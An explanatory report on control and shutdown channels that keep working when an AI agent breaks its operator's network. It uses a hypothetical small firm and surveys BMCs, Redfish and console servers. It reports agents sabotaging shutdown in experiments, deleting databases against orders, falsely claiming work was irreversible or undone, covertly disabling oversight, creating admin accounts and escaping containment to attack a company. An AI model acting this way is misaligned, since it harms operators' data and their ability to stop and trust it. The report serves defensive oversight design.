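# Shutdown and control channels that keep working when an AI agent breaks its environment

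## What is an out-of-band control channel?

An out-of-band control channel is a way to inspect, repair or stop a computer system without sending messages through that system. Telephone companies, internet providers and data centers have kept such channels for decades, because people who administer a network over the network itself can easily cut their own connection. AI agents create the same problem in many more places. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems through tools such as a command line, over many steps and often with little supervision. Its operator, the person or organization that runs it, must be able to stop it. If the agent administers the operator's network, one wrong change, even one made without ill intent, can leave the agent running and the operator locked out.

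A control channel is any path by which operators inspect, limit, repair or stop a system. A shutdown channel is a control channel that can only stop it. Network engineers classify these channels by the route they take. *Operational Security Requirements for Large Internet Service Provider (ISP) IP Network Infrastructure* (Jones, 2004) defined in-band management as management over the same channels and interfaces that carry customers' data. Out-of-band management uses separate ones, such as a cable into a router's console port (a socket for text commands) or a network used only for management. *Current Operational Security Practices in Internet Service Provider Environments* (Kaeo, 2007) surveyed large providers and found that most preferred to manage their equipment out-of-band, and that console access was always out-of-band.

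A router's control channel is out-of-band if its commands travel on a separate path from customers' traffic. An agent with administrator rights can change much more than traffic, so a channel for controlling one must be separate in more ways. Such a channel is in-band if it shares a network, operating system or logins with the system it controls, and out-of-band if it depends on none of them.

### A firm with one server and one router

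Suppose a firm of a dozen people has one server, which holds its files and customer records, and one router, which connects the office to the internet. An AI agent administers both. The program that runs the agent is on the server. This program sends text to a model in a provider's data center and carries out the commands that come back. Nobody on the staff is a network engineer. The owner often works from home and has three ways to stop the agent: type "stop" in its chat window, press a button in a phone app that sends an order to a stop program on the server, or log in to the server remotely and end the agent's process.

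Administrator rights let the agent install and delete software, create and remove accounts, replace passwords and access keys, and switch off logging. It can also change the firewall rules that control which traffic the server accepts, and change where the router sends traffic. All of this is part of the work the firm bought it to do.

All three of the owner's channels are in-band, and the chat window is the weakest. Whatever the owner types there reaches the model as more text, and what happens next depends on the model's output. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) calls such an instruction only another consideration that the model weighs. Perez cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish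 a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above anything the user types, made most models more likely to resist. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often a working agent would ignore its owner, but the results are enough to rule out relying on the chat window alone to stop an agent.

The phone button and the remote login are useful because they bypass the model. As Perez points out, a model can only request that an email be sent, and an ordinary program sends it. If someone revokes that program's credentials or cuts its connection, the model's output has no effect. In the firm, though, the program, its credentials and its connection are all on machines that the agent administers. Perez's remedy of cutting off the program therefore works only from somewhere the agent cannot reach.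 Perez likewise concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

A kill switch can be external to a model's code and still be in-band. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI kill switches, starts from the factory emergency stop, where the power to halt a machine lies in its surroundings rather than in the machine. But the paper's "external" switch works through web pages, tool outputs and other material that the agent reads, so it is in-band because it depends on the model taking in the message and complying.

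### Path, authority, effect, confirmation

A stop order has to reach the system (path), the system has to accept it (authority), the running process has to end (effect), and the operator has to learn that it ended (confirmation). Any one of these can fail while the others still work, as three routine changes by the firm's agent show.

Suppose the agent tidies the router's routing table, the list that determines where each packet goes next, and deletes the entry that leads back to the owner's home connection. The owner's password is still valid and the stop program is still listening, but nothing the owner sends gets an answer. The path is gone. (Had the agent cut the whole office off the internet, it would have lost its own model too and issued no new commands. Anything it had already started would have carried on, with the owner still outside.)

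Jones describes nearly the same case, but with a human at fault. An engineer mistakenly disables routing on the only gateway router of an unstaffed data center, and the only way in is a slow modem on the console port. Jones therefore requires a console that works independently of the parts of the router that forward traffic. Behringer, in a draft design for networks that manage themselves, says that changes to addresses, routing and security policies may make a device unreachable. An administrator who shuts down the interface carrying the current session can be locked out permanently, and traditionally only the console can restore access.

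Now suppose the agent leaves the router alone but removes accounts that look unused, including the owner's. The owner can still reach the server but can't log in. The owner has lost authority, in the narrow sense that the machine no longer accepts their credentials. (Most of Perez's study is about a separate question, who is legally entitled to order a stop.) A separate cable would not help by itself. As Jones remarks, a console is of little use if nobody can log in to the device through it when the network is down, so the console should offer a fallback login that needs neither a working network nor any outside service.

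The third change is to the server's firewall. The agent closes a port (a numbered entrance for one kind of traffic) that it does not recognize, and the stop program uses that port. The owner can still reach the server and still has a valid login, but the firewall discards the stop order from the phone, so the order has no effect and the agent's process keeps running. The owner can log in by hand instead, if they notice that the button did nothing. Which requirement a closed port removes depends on the port. If the agent had closed the one for remote login, the owner would have lost that path instead.

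The effect of a stop is harder to define than its path or authority, because "the agent" may be several things running at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that stopping one agent is not enough if it has started sub-processes or delegated work to other agents, and that overseers need a reliable record of all of them. The effect also depends on where the stop acts. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the mechanism. A monitoring system passes the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. A cache in that permission check causes the delay.

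A check that can refuse the agent's next request to the model would keep working even if the agent wrecked every machine it administers, provided that the machines running the model are not among them. The firm's owner would benefit a good deal from an equivalent check at the model provider. But refusing the next request would not stop a script that the agent has already launched on the server, because the script needs no further output from the model.

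The owner also needs confirmation that the shutdown worked. After the route change, and again after the port closure, the owner presses the button and gets no reply, but a server that had halted as ordered would also send no reply. Without some independent sign, the owner cannot tell success from either kind of failure, and may well believe the agent is off when it is still running. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide to the emergency shutdown systems that some US politicians want to require for AI, lists two questions for policymakers to settle: who owns the mechanism, and how anyone will evaluate and verify the intervention. TechTarget recommends that firms run shutdown drills on agents in live use to measure the response time and check that the agent's credentials are actually revoked.

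### How separate is separate enough?

Few channels are out-of-band in every respect. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) distinguishes physical separation, which uses dedicated cables, devices and administrators' workstations, from virtual separation, in which management traffic shares the ordinary links but software keeps it apart. It rates physical separation as the most secure but notes that it can be expensive. It also warns of a flaw that designers of virtual separation often overlook: if both networks use the same login server, an intruder who takes over that server can cross from one to the other. A shared login system can also cut off the owner without any intruder. If the owner's emergency route into the server checks passwords against a directory that the agent maintains, the route is out-of-band for path but in-band for authority,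 and deleting the owner's account from that directory would close it.

Virtual separation has another weakness: the settings that keep the two kinds of traffic apart are on the router and the switches, so an agent that administers those devices can undo the separation with the same sort of edit that broke the route. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018) proposes an alternative for organizations that cannot afford a second network, including smaller providers and most enterprises. Its management network runs over the ordinary equipment but builds itself automatically, and operators and automation software must not be able to disrupt it by changing the configuration. The paper acknowledges that an in-band design can never match the separation of a physically distinct network. The firm can still apply the configuration rule to any channel by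 checking whether a change the agent is able to make would break it.

### Accident, intruder, adversary

How much a channel has to withstand depends on why the operator needs it. Three cases make very different demands.

In the first case, the agent breaks something by accident, as in every example so far. Writing about human administrators, Kaeo observed that configuration errors and software bugs can be as devastating to a network as a deliberate attack, and are nearly impossible to prevent altogether. In Perez's reading of the evidence, agents usually cause accidents by drifting, taking one small, sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line. Drift is often detectable. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. To be useful after an accident, the channel has to be independent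 enough to survive the loss of the network, the firewall settings and the accounts. It does not have to be hidden, because nothing is looking for it, so an old modem on a console port would be enough.

In the second case an intruder uses the agent, either by feeding it instructions or by taking over its logins, and gains whatever access the agent has. If the agent's accounts open the control channel, the intruder can also use it to shut the owner out or shut the firm down. So the channel must be able to tell the operator from a stranger, and the agent's own machine must offer no way into it. Perez describes a real deployment in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to someone who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. The shutdown worked, but nobody had checked whether that person had the authority to order it. This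 requirement is in tension with the first one. Jones recommends the fall-back login but warns that it may become a back door.

The third case is an agent that acts against its operators. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and try to defeat it. It is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary use. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks in which resistance to shutdown was among the least common misbehaviors, at about 16%. That rate is far below those from staged dilemmas, but still worrying for an agent that controls the router.

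In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested with reduced safeguards broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Perez takes this as proof that strategic resistance now happens outside the laboratory. The incident is strong evidence that agents can defeat containment, but weaker evidence about shutdown, because in Perez's account Hugging Face stopped the attack from outside, and nobody describes the agents resisting an order to halt.

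The channel must keep working even if such an agent knows about it and searches for a way to disable it. This rules out any design that is safe only if the agent never has a reason to look. Confirmation becomes the hard part, because models in experiments have covertly disabled the mechanisms that oversee them and then denied it when questioned. The owner therefore can't rely on a report from the agent or on a log that the agent can edit, and would need a reading from something the agent does not administer, which the firm does not currently have.

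## What have AI agents broken, and how were they stopped?

Nine incidents from 2024 to 2026 have enough published detail to show what an AI agent was doing, what it damaged and how the incident ended. The agent locked its operator out of a machine in only one of them. More often, the operator could still reach everything that mattered, but the agent had finished before anyone noticed, or people noticed and let it continue.

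The control channel failed in only some of these cases. Sometimes an operator tried to step in and the order had no effect. Sometimes the agent's login allowed an action that nobody had approved. In the most serious case, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, staff had a working way to stop the agents but at first decided not to use it.

### The order had no effect

In February 2026, an AI agent started deleting the email of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent ran on her Mac mini through OpenClaw, software for running agents on the user's own computer. In posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue said that she could not stop the agent from her phone and that the deletions ended only when she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

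According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once. Goldman (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". The real inbox presumably held much more text, enough to trigger a compaction that never happened in the test.

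Nobody has published how long the deletions continued after her first order to stop. Goldman reports that the whole inbox was deleted, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 deleted messages.

The confirmation rule and the orders from the phone had the same weakness, because both were text for the model to read. The orders may have failed because they waited in a queue behind the deletions, or because the model received them and carried on. Yue stopped the agent by acting on the process itself from the Mac mini's keyboard. The keyboard was a different path from the phone, but it was not fully out-of-band, because it relied on the same operating system as the agent. Yue could use it because the agent had left that system and her login alone.

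Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure at an Australian telecommunications company, where a bot kept dispatching technicians while staff tried to stop it. Ending such an agent's process does not recall technicians who are already on the road. Among the twelve kinds of failure in their study, they distinguish cases where nobody could intervene in time from cases where someone intervened without success. Yue's case and the telecom case are both of the second kind.

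The only true lockout comes from a blog post, Rentier Digital's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*. The writer had asked an AI assistant to check a rented server's remote-login settings and performance and report back. The assistant listed seven problems. The writer approved two fixes, but within thirty seconds the assistant had made seven changes. One contained a syntax error that kept the remote-login service from restarting, and another deleted the administrator's access keys. The writer normally had no other way into the server.

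Getting back in took about two hours. The hosting company offered a console (a screen and keyboard connection that does not depend on the remote-login service), but the writer had never tried it, and it produced the wrong characters when used with a French keyboard. That alone took an hour. The assistant eventually found a workaround, and the writer could repair the login settings.

This agent had damaged both the path and the authority, since the administrator's keys would have been missing even with the login service running again. But the agent appears to have worked from the writer's own computer, over the same remote login, so it locked itself out too. The writer needed the console only for repairs, not to stop the agent. An agent running on the server could have kept working while its owner was locked out.

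The post is undated, nobody else has confirmed it, and its author writes to entertain. The failure is still plausible because human administrators have made the same mistake for decades.

### The agent's login was good for too much

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Jer Crane, the company's founder, was using the agent, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent had access to a token (a password for programs) that was far more powerful than the task required, and used it to delete the live database with a single command.

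The same command wiped the backups because PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, had set up its service in a way that allowed it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to Hewlett's *How an AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in Nine Seconds* (2026).

Nobody can read an alert, understand it and press a button in nine seconds, so a shutdown channel would have been useless here, however carefully Crane had separated it from the agent. Once the agent had sent the command, Crane could only try to recover the data. Hewlett blames the token, and calls the model the least interesting part of the story. That conclusion suits Hewlett's employer, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, but the timing supports it. Giving the agent a weaker token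 could have prevented the loss, as could designing Railway's service so that one command could not destroy a database and its backups together.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, also learned of a deletion after it had happened. In July 2025 he was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during the freeze. Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware. Dhaka Stream reports that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

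*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures for people who design safety tests, records that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. The freeze consisted only of these instructions, and the agent's access evidently stayed the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded that an agent working on a development version should never have been able to delete production data. Revoking the agent's write access to the database would have enforced the freeze even if the model didn't follow its instructions.

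After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that covers database changes, and Masad said that restoring a project took one click. An operator who asks an agent whether it has stopped or undone its work can also get a wrong answer. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, lists a case in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized settings change when it had not.

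In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The *Financial Times*, citing four unnamed people, traced the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but Amazon disputes this account. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Kiro's solution was to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the newspaper's report as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes.

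Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a login), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The company told CRN that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

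In both accounts, the agent had permissions that nobody had meant it to have. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but an ordinary developer tool deletes an environment when a person chooses that command, and in the newspaper's account the agent chose it. Peer review helps in either case if the agent cannot skip it. Neither account covers when the agent stopped or whether anyone tried to stop it. The 13 hours is how long customers went without the service, and the agent may have run for much less time.

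### People let it run

An early and fairly harmless case occurred in 2024, when AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent on his laptop to find his desktop computer on the local network and connect to it, then forgot about the agent. When he came back ten minutes later, it had connected, upgraded the desktop's software, including the core of the operating system, and edited the startup settings. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* explains that the connection needed no password and carried full administrator rights. Shlegeris was amused and let the agent continue. He wrote in a post quoted by Neowin that the computer no longer starts. He could have stopped the agent any time after he returned, but it may already have done that damage.

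OpenAI's staff faced a more serious version of this choice in June 2026, while testing how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published that August, a security monitor raised an alert on June 27 about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to one of these tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

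A week later, late on July 4, sustained activity by the agents made an internal service unavailable. Responders looked again on July 5 and this time found signs of a serious compromise. They took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, and added further restrictions on July 6. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began the next day.

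The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's defenders did not know whose agents they were fighting. They first turned to Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so they switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

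Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not end their processes, which ran at OpenAI. The tests there continued, and a monitor raised another alert on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained further access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Early on July 20, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day they also blocked the test from starting anywhere in the company, reduced network access and told Hugging Face what they had found. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

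Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the test. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models behind the incident was off. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29, staff found one more version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down too. For four weeks, OpenAI had more trouble deciding to order a stop, and then identifying everything the order had to cover, than making a stop take effect.

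The June 27 advice looks bad in retrospect, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as May. But the responders were looking at a test that was supposed to elicit hacking, so an alert about hacking-like activity must have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere. Ending one run probably would not have been enough anyway, since a two-day halt and new restrictions in July were not. The decision to resume on July 7 may have done more harm. By then the responders had evidence of a compromise, although the people leading the incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating with one another.

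Much of OpenAI's plan of action is technical: tighter network controls, closer monitoring and changes to how it trains its models. For incident response, the company is writing down which signals require staff to escalate, which teams must take part, and who has the right to pause or terminate an activity and to approve its return. A fast switch such as Control Room does not replace these rules, because it acts only after someone has decided to stop a job, and on June 27 the decision was to carry on.

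The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced the same decision a few weeks later and made it quickly. Its staff had run agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access open and some of the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected the code.

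An alert about unusual outgoing data reached AISI's security team on the morning of July 28. Within minutes staff were reviewing the agent's actions, and within an hour they had terminated every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, without waiting to learn which were involved.

Stopping the unsanctioned activity took an hour, but it had begun on July 25 and went unnoticed for up to three days because AISI relied on general network monitoring and did not monitor the tests themselves as they ran. AISI is now adding live monitoring of the tests.

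AISI took an hour and OpenAI took five and a half, but the comparison is not quite fair. AISI had 122 runs to end, while OpenAI's incident involved about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had also disclosed its incident a week earlier, which may have made AISI's team quicker to suspect a serious problem.

Late detection seems to be common. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported agents breaking out of containment. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that security specialists were surprised that AI labs lacked the controls to see this in real time, but not that the agents escaped. One company, Horizon3.ai, had watched a prototype leave a founder's home network in 2019.

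### One lockout in nine

In a lockout, operators can no longer log in to or reach a system they own. Only the rented server clearly qualifies. Shlegeris's desktop comes close, since nobody could log in to it, but he could still repair it in person. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* lists another computer that failed to start after an agent changed core configuration files, despite explicit orders not to modify existing code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 207 incidents and exploits involving damage to files or leaks from them. In one, an agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost the server settings and access tokens inside.

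None of the nine agents locked its operator out and kept working, which is the situation an out-of-band channel has to handle. OpenAI's agents came closest when they gave themselves administrator accounts, but they left the responders' access in place, and the responders used it to delete those accounts.

One in nine can't be treated as a rate, because these cases became public only when someone chose to write about them, and the dramatic ones get the most attention. An engineer who loses remote access after an agent's bad edit and gets back in through a console ten minutes later has no reason to tell anyone, so lockouts could be a good deal more common than they appear from the published cases. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Most of what is known about PocketOS, the OpenClaw agent and the rented server comes from the people affected, who had no duty to give a complete account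 and in some cases were angry. The organizations investigated the two sets of cyber tests thoroughly, but the test conditions were unusual, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is outside testing.

Larger collections of incidents help less than their size suggests. Perez started with some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI of every kind, had two language models from different laboratories code them independently, and kept 1,213. About 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The finding for agents fits poorly with the nine cases, in which the technical means usually existed. The mismatch may come partly from labels, since a nine-second deletion can count as a missing brake or as excessive authority, and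 partly from operators, since OpenAI and AISI have security teams on call and most people who run agents do not.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is more useful on consequences. Among cases where the report showed whether the user got the data back, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Replit's and PocketOS's customers were luckier than many, and an operator who stops an agent successfully may still be unable to recover the data.

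People who report incidents seldom record attempts to stop the agent. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public databases and found that the interaction between person and agent was among the least consistently recorded details. They also checked a sample of the records their search had missed and found that about 8% of that sample belonged in the collection.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents in detail. In thirteen, according to the sources, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In five, the sources don't mention whether the agent stopped. Google's Gemini was among the agents that did stop, ending all three of its intrusions on its own once it recognized that the target was real. The incident reports omit how many earlier attempts the agents made and how many of those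 the defenses blocked, so nobody can calculate how often containment holds.

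## How do operators reach a machine that has gone offline?

When an AI assistant broke remote login on a rented server, the owner could repair it through the hosting company's console. Data centers keep several such routes to each machine because no staff may be on site. Each route works only as long as the failure doesn't affect the things it depends on, such as a cable, a power supply, a password or a phone company.

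A server that has stopped answering may be off, or it may be running normally behind a bad firewall rule, so operators need a way to inspect the machine as well as stop it.

### A second computer on the main board

Most data-center servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that can monitor, restart and reinstall the server even when its operating system is down. The BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and software. Its hardware is modest. Graphcore's *IPU-Machine BMC specification* lists 1 GB of memory, 128 MB of flash storage for booting and a gigabit network connection for the BMC in one of the company's AI machines. Manufacturers use their own brand names for BMCs, such as iLO at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and iDRAC at Dell.

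A BMC runs on standby power, a small supply that stays live even when the server is off, as long as the server has mains power. In an Intel design reproduced in ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, standby power feeds the BMC and its memory, the network ports that carry management traffic, and an emergency management port. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as separate from the operating system and the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.

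When eWeek described BMCs in 2005, they already recorded temperatures, fan speeds, voltage changes, power failures and opened cases, and could send alerts over the network. According to HPE (2025), a current model, iLO 7, also measures the server's power draw, keeps a health log isolated from the operating system, and can send alerts even if the server has no operating system.

These readings could give the owner of the small firm whose agent administers its only server the independent confirmation of a shutdown that the firm lacks. If the BMC reports that the server is off and drawing only standby power, no agent is running on it, whatever the chat window shows.

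The BMC can also switch the server on, turn it off or restart it. It can send the operating system a request for an orderly shutdown, which works only if the operating system responds, or it can force the power off, like holding down the power button on a laptop.

For repairs, the BMC provides a remote console, which sends the server's screen to the operator's browser and passes back keystrokes and mouse movements. The operator can see the startup messages, menus and login prompt, but still needs a valid password to log in. A feature called virtual media attaches a disk image, stored on the operator's laptop or a web server, as if it were a disc in the server's drive. The server can start from that image, so the operator can run repair tools or reinstall the operating system remotely.

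All of this requires mains power, a healthy BMC, a network path to it and a login it accepts. By default, iLO gets its network address from a DHCP server, which in a small office usually runs on the router. If an agent misconfigures that server, the BMC may be left without an address and unreachable over the network. A fixed address avoids this problem.

Operators also need a login that works during an outage. iLO holds up to 12 local accounts, but larger organizations connect it to a central login directory instead. HPE suggests that they also keep at least one local administrator account. Without one, nobody could log in to the BMC while the directory was down.

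### IPMI and Redfish

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a standard backed by Intel, Dell, HPE and NEC, has given operators one set of commands for servers from different makers since 1998. Intel's version 2.0 specification covers sensor readings, event logs, remote restarts, power switching, and alerts that the hardware sends without help from software on the server. Operators can send commands over a local network or a serial line, including through a modem. A standard hard reset restarts the server but leaves the baseboard management controller (BMC) running, so it doesn't cut the operator's connection to the BMC.

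IPMI is now a legacy standard, though plenty of equipment still uses it. Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (June 2020) announced that the standard's four backers planned no further updates. It encouraged buyers to consider a more modern interface with better security, such as Redfish.

DMTF, an industry standards body, launched Redfish in 2015 to replace older protocols and still updates it. The *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) accompanies an April 2026 release. With Redfish, the BMC runs a small web server, and the operator's software sends it encrypted requests, like those a browser sends, to read a temperature or change the power state. Some BMCs, including Graphcore's, accept both Redfish and an older protocol.

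The firm could use Redfish to fix its stop button. The phone app could send Redfish requests to the BMC instead of contacting the stop program on the server. The first request would force the power off, and the second would check that the server is off. Neither would involve the server's operating system.

HPE's *The iLO Redfish Host Interface (Virtual NIC)* describes Redfish access as out-of-band when the request enters the BMC through its external network port. HPE also provides an internal connection that lets the server's own operating system send requests to the BMC, so using Redfish does not by itself make a channel out-of-band. An agent with administrator rights on the server can use this internal connection too. The BMC should therefore accept only logins that the agent does not hold.

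The settings menu shown while the server starts needs the same protection, because anyone using it can change iLO's accounts and network settings. HPE lets operators require a login for that menu or disable it. BMCs are also useful to intruders, and CISA warns that operators often overlook BMC passwords, updates and network separation.

### A dedicated port or a shared one

A BMC can have its own network port or share one with the server's ordinary traffic. According to Dell's setup guide, *PowerEdge*, administrators can choose either a dedicated port that the operating system does not share or one of up to four ordinary ports. Sharing saves cabling, and Dell notes that it also lets a second ordinary port take over if the first fails. Dell disables this failover option for the dedicated port.

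A baseboard management controller (BMC) that shares a network port with its server still has its own network address. The network card passes traffic for that address to the BMC before it reaches the operating system, so a rule in the server's firewall does not block that traffic.

The shared port is vulnerable to anything that disturbs the card or the network around it. HPE warns that the BMC loses its network connection for two to eight seconds at various points while the server is starting, and whenever the operating system loads or unloads the card's driver. Each gap can disconnect the remote console and any virtual disk while an operator is using them to repair a startup problem. The shared connection also runs at no more than 100 megabits per second, so a 5-gigabyte installation image takes nearly seven minutes to transfer at best.

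A more serious risk comes from network-card teaming, which combines several ports so that they share the load or stand in for one another. In some teaming modes, the switch ignores the BMC's port or sends the BMC's traffic to a different one. HPE warns that either will block the BMC's communications. An agent could choose such a mode while doing what its operator asked, such as speeding up file transfers. Operators might not notice that the BMC was unreachable until they needed it.

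HPE prefers a dedicated port on a separate network. Buyers should check that they have one, because some HPE servers need an optional module before the BMC can use a network at all. Without the module, operators can reach the BMC only through the server itself or, on models that have one, a service socket on the case. Dell requires a license for the dedicated port on some of its servers.

### Consoles, power strips and a second way in

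A dedicated port adds little if its cable runs to the same switch as everything else. Data centers therefore connect their BMCs to a separate management network with its own switches and cables. Qumulo, a data-storage company, recommends one so that administrators can reach machines while the ordinary network is down, overloaded or being reconfigured. The management network depends on its own switches, their power supply and a route from the operators' computers. If it shares no equipment with the ordinary network, it keeps working whatever an agent does to that network.

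Most routers and switches don't have the BMC found in servers, but they usually have a console port. A console server is a box with a row of serial ports, each cabled to one device's console port. Operators log in to the box over the management network, choose a device and get the same text session they would get from a laptop plugged directly into it.

That session keeps working after a route is deleted or a network port is closed, but the device must be running well enough to respond, and the operator usually needs a password. A server must also be set up to accept logins on its serial port, and many are not by default.

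A switched power strip has sockets that operators can turn on and off over the network. It depends only on its own controller, its own power and its network connection, so it can stop a server whose operating system and BMC have both frozen. The server loses any data it has not yet written to disk. The BMC goes down too, because its standby power comes from the same socket. Many servers have two power supplies on separate strips, and the operator has to switch off both sockets to stop them.

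Restoring the power can also restart the agent. Servers have a setting that determines whether they start automatically when power returns, and the program that runs the agent may then start automatically too. An owner who wants the agent to stay off should leave the socket off, or configure the server in advance to stay off until the BMC turns it on.

An operator at home can't use any of this equipment if the only route to it runs through the broken router. Larger sites therefore install a second connection to the management network, either a line from another carrier or a cellular router. The modem Jones described in 2004 served the same purpose.

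A cellular link needs a signal inside the building, an active SIM card, a working mobile network and electricity. It keeps working despite any fault in the site's own router or main line. A second fixed line is usually faster, but it may enter the building through the same duct as the first. Hidden dependencies like this have disabled emergency channels in real outages.

### Three failures at the small firm

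Suppose the firm's owner buys a management switch, a cellular router, a switched power strip and a console server cabled to the office router and the server. The server's BMC uses its dedicated port. The agent has no login to any of this equipment, and the owner is at home.

Now the agent adds a firewall rule that blocks remote login to the server. The server and the agent both keep running. The owner connects over the cellular link, opens the BMC's remote console, logs in as if at the server's own keyboard, ends the agent's process and deletes the rule. If the agent has also removed the owner's account, the owner can't get past the login prompt but can still force the server off. The console server provides a similar prompt over its serial cable. Cutting power at the power strip would also stop the agent, but a saved firewall rule would still block remote login after a restart.

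Suppose instead that the agent deletes the router's route to the owner's home. The owner can no longer reach anything through the office line. That would include the BMC if it were on a shared port, although a colleague in the office could probably still reach it. The owner can use the cellular link to turn off the server through the BMC, which stops the agent from making further changes but does not repair the router. To repair it, the owner needs the console server's cable to the router and a router login that the agent has not deleted.

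In the last case, the agent edits the startup settings and the server's operating system no longer starts, which is roughly what happened to Buck Shlegeris's desktop. The agent's process has ended along with everything else on the server, so the owner needs to repair the machine. The BMC's console shows where the startup fails, and virtual media lets the owner start from a repair disk or reinstall. The serial cable helps only if someone has already configured the server to send its startup menu over it. Cutting and restoring the power will usually lead to the same error.

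| Channel and route from the owner's home | Firewall rule blocks remote login | Wrong router setting | Operating system will not start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login, office line | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| BMC on a shared port, office line | Works | Fails | Works, with short interruptions |
| BMC on a dedicated port, cellular link | Works | Can stop the server but not repair the router | Works, including reinstallation |
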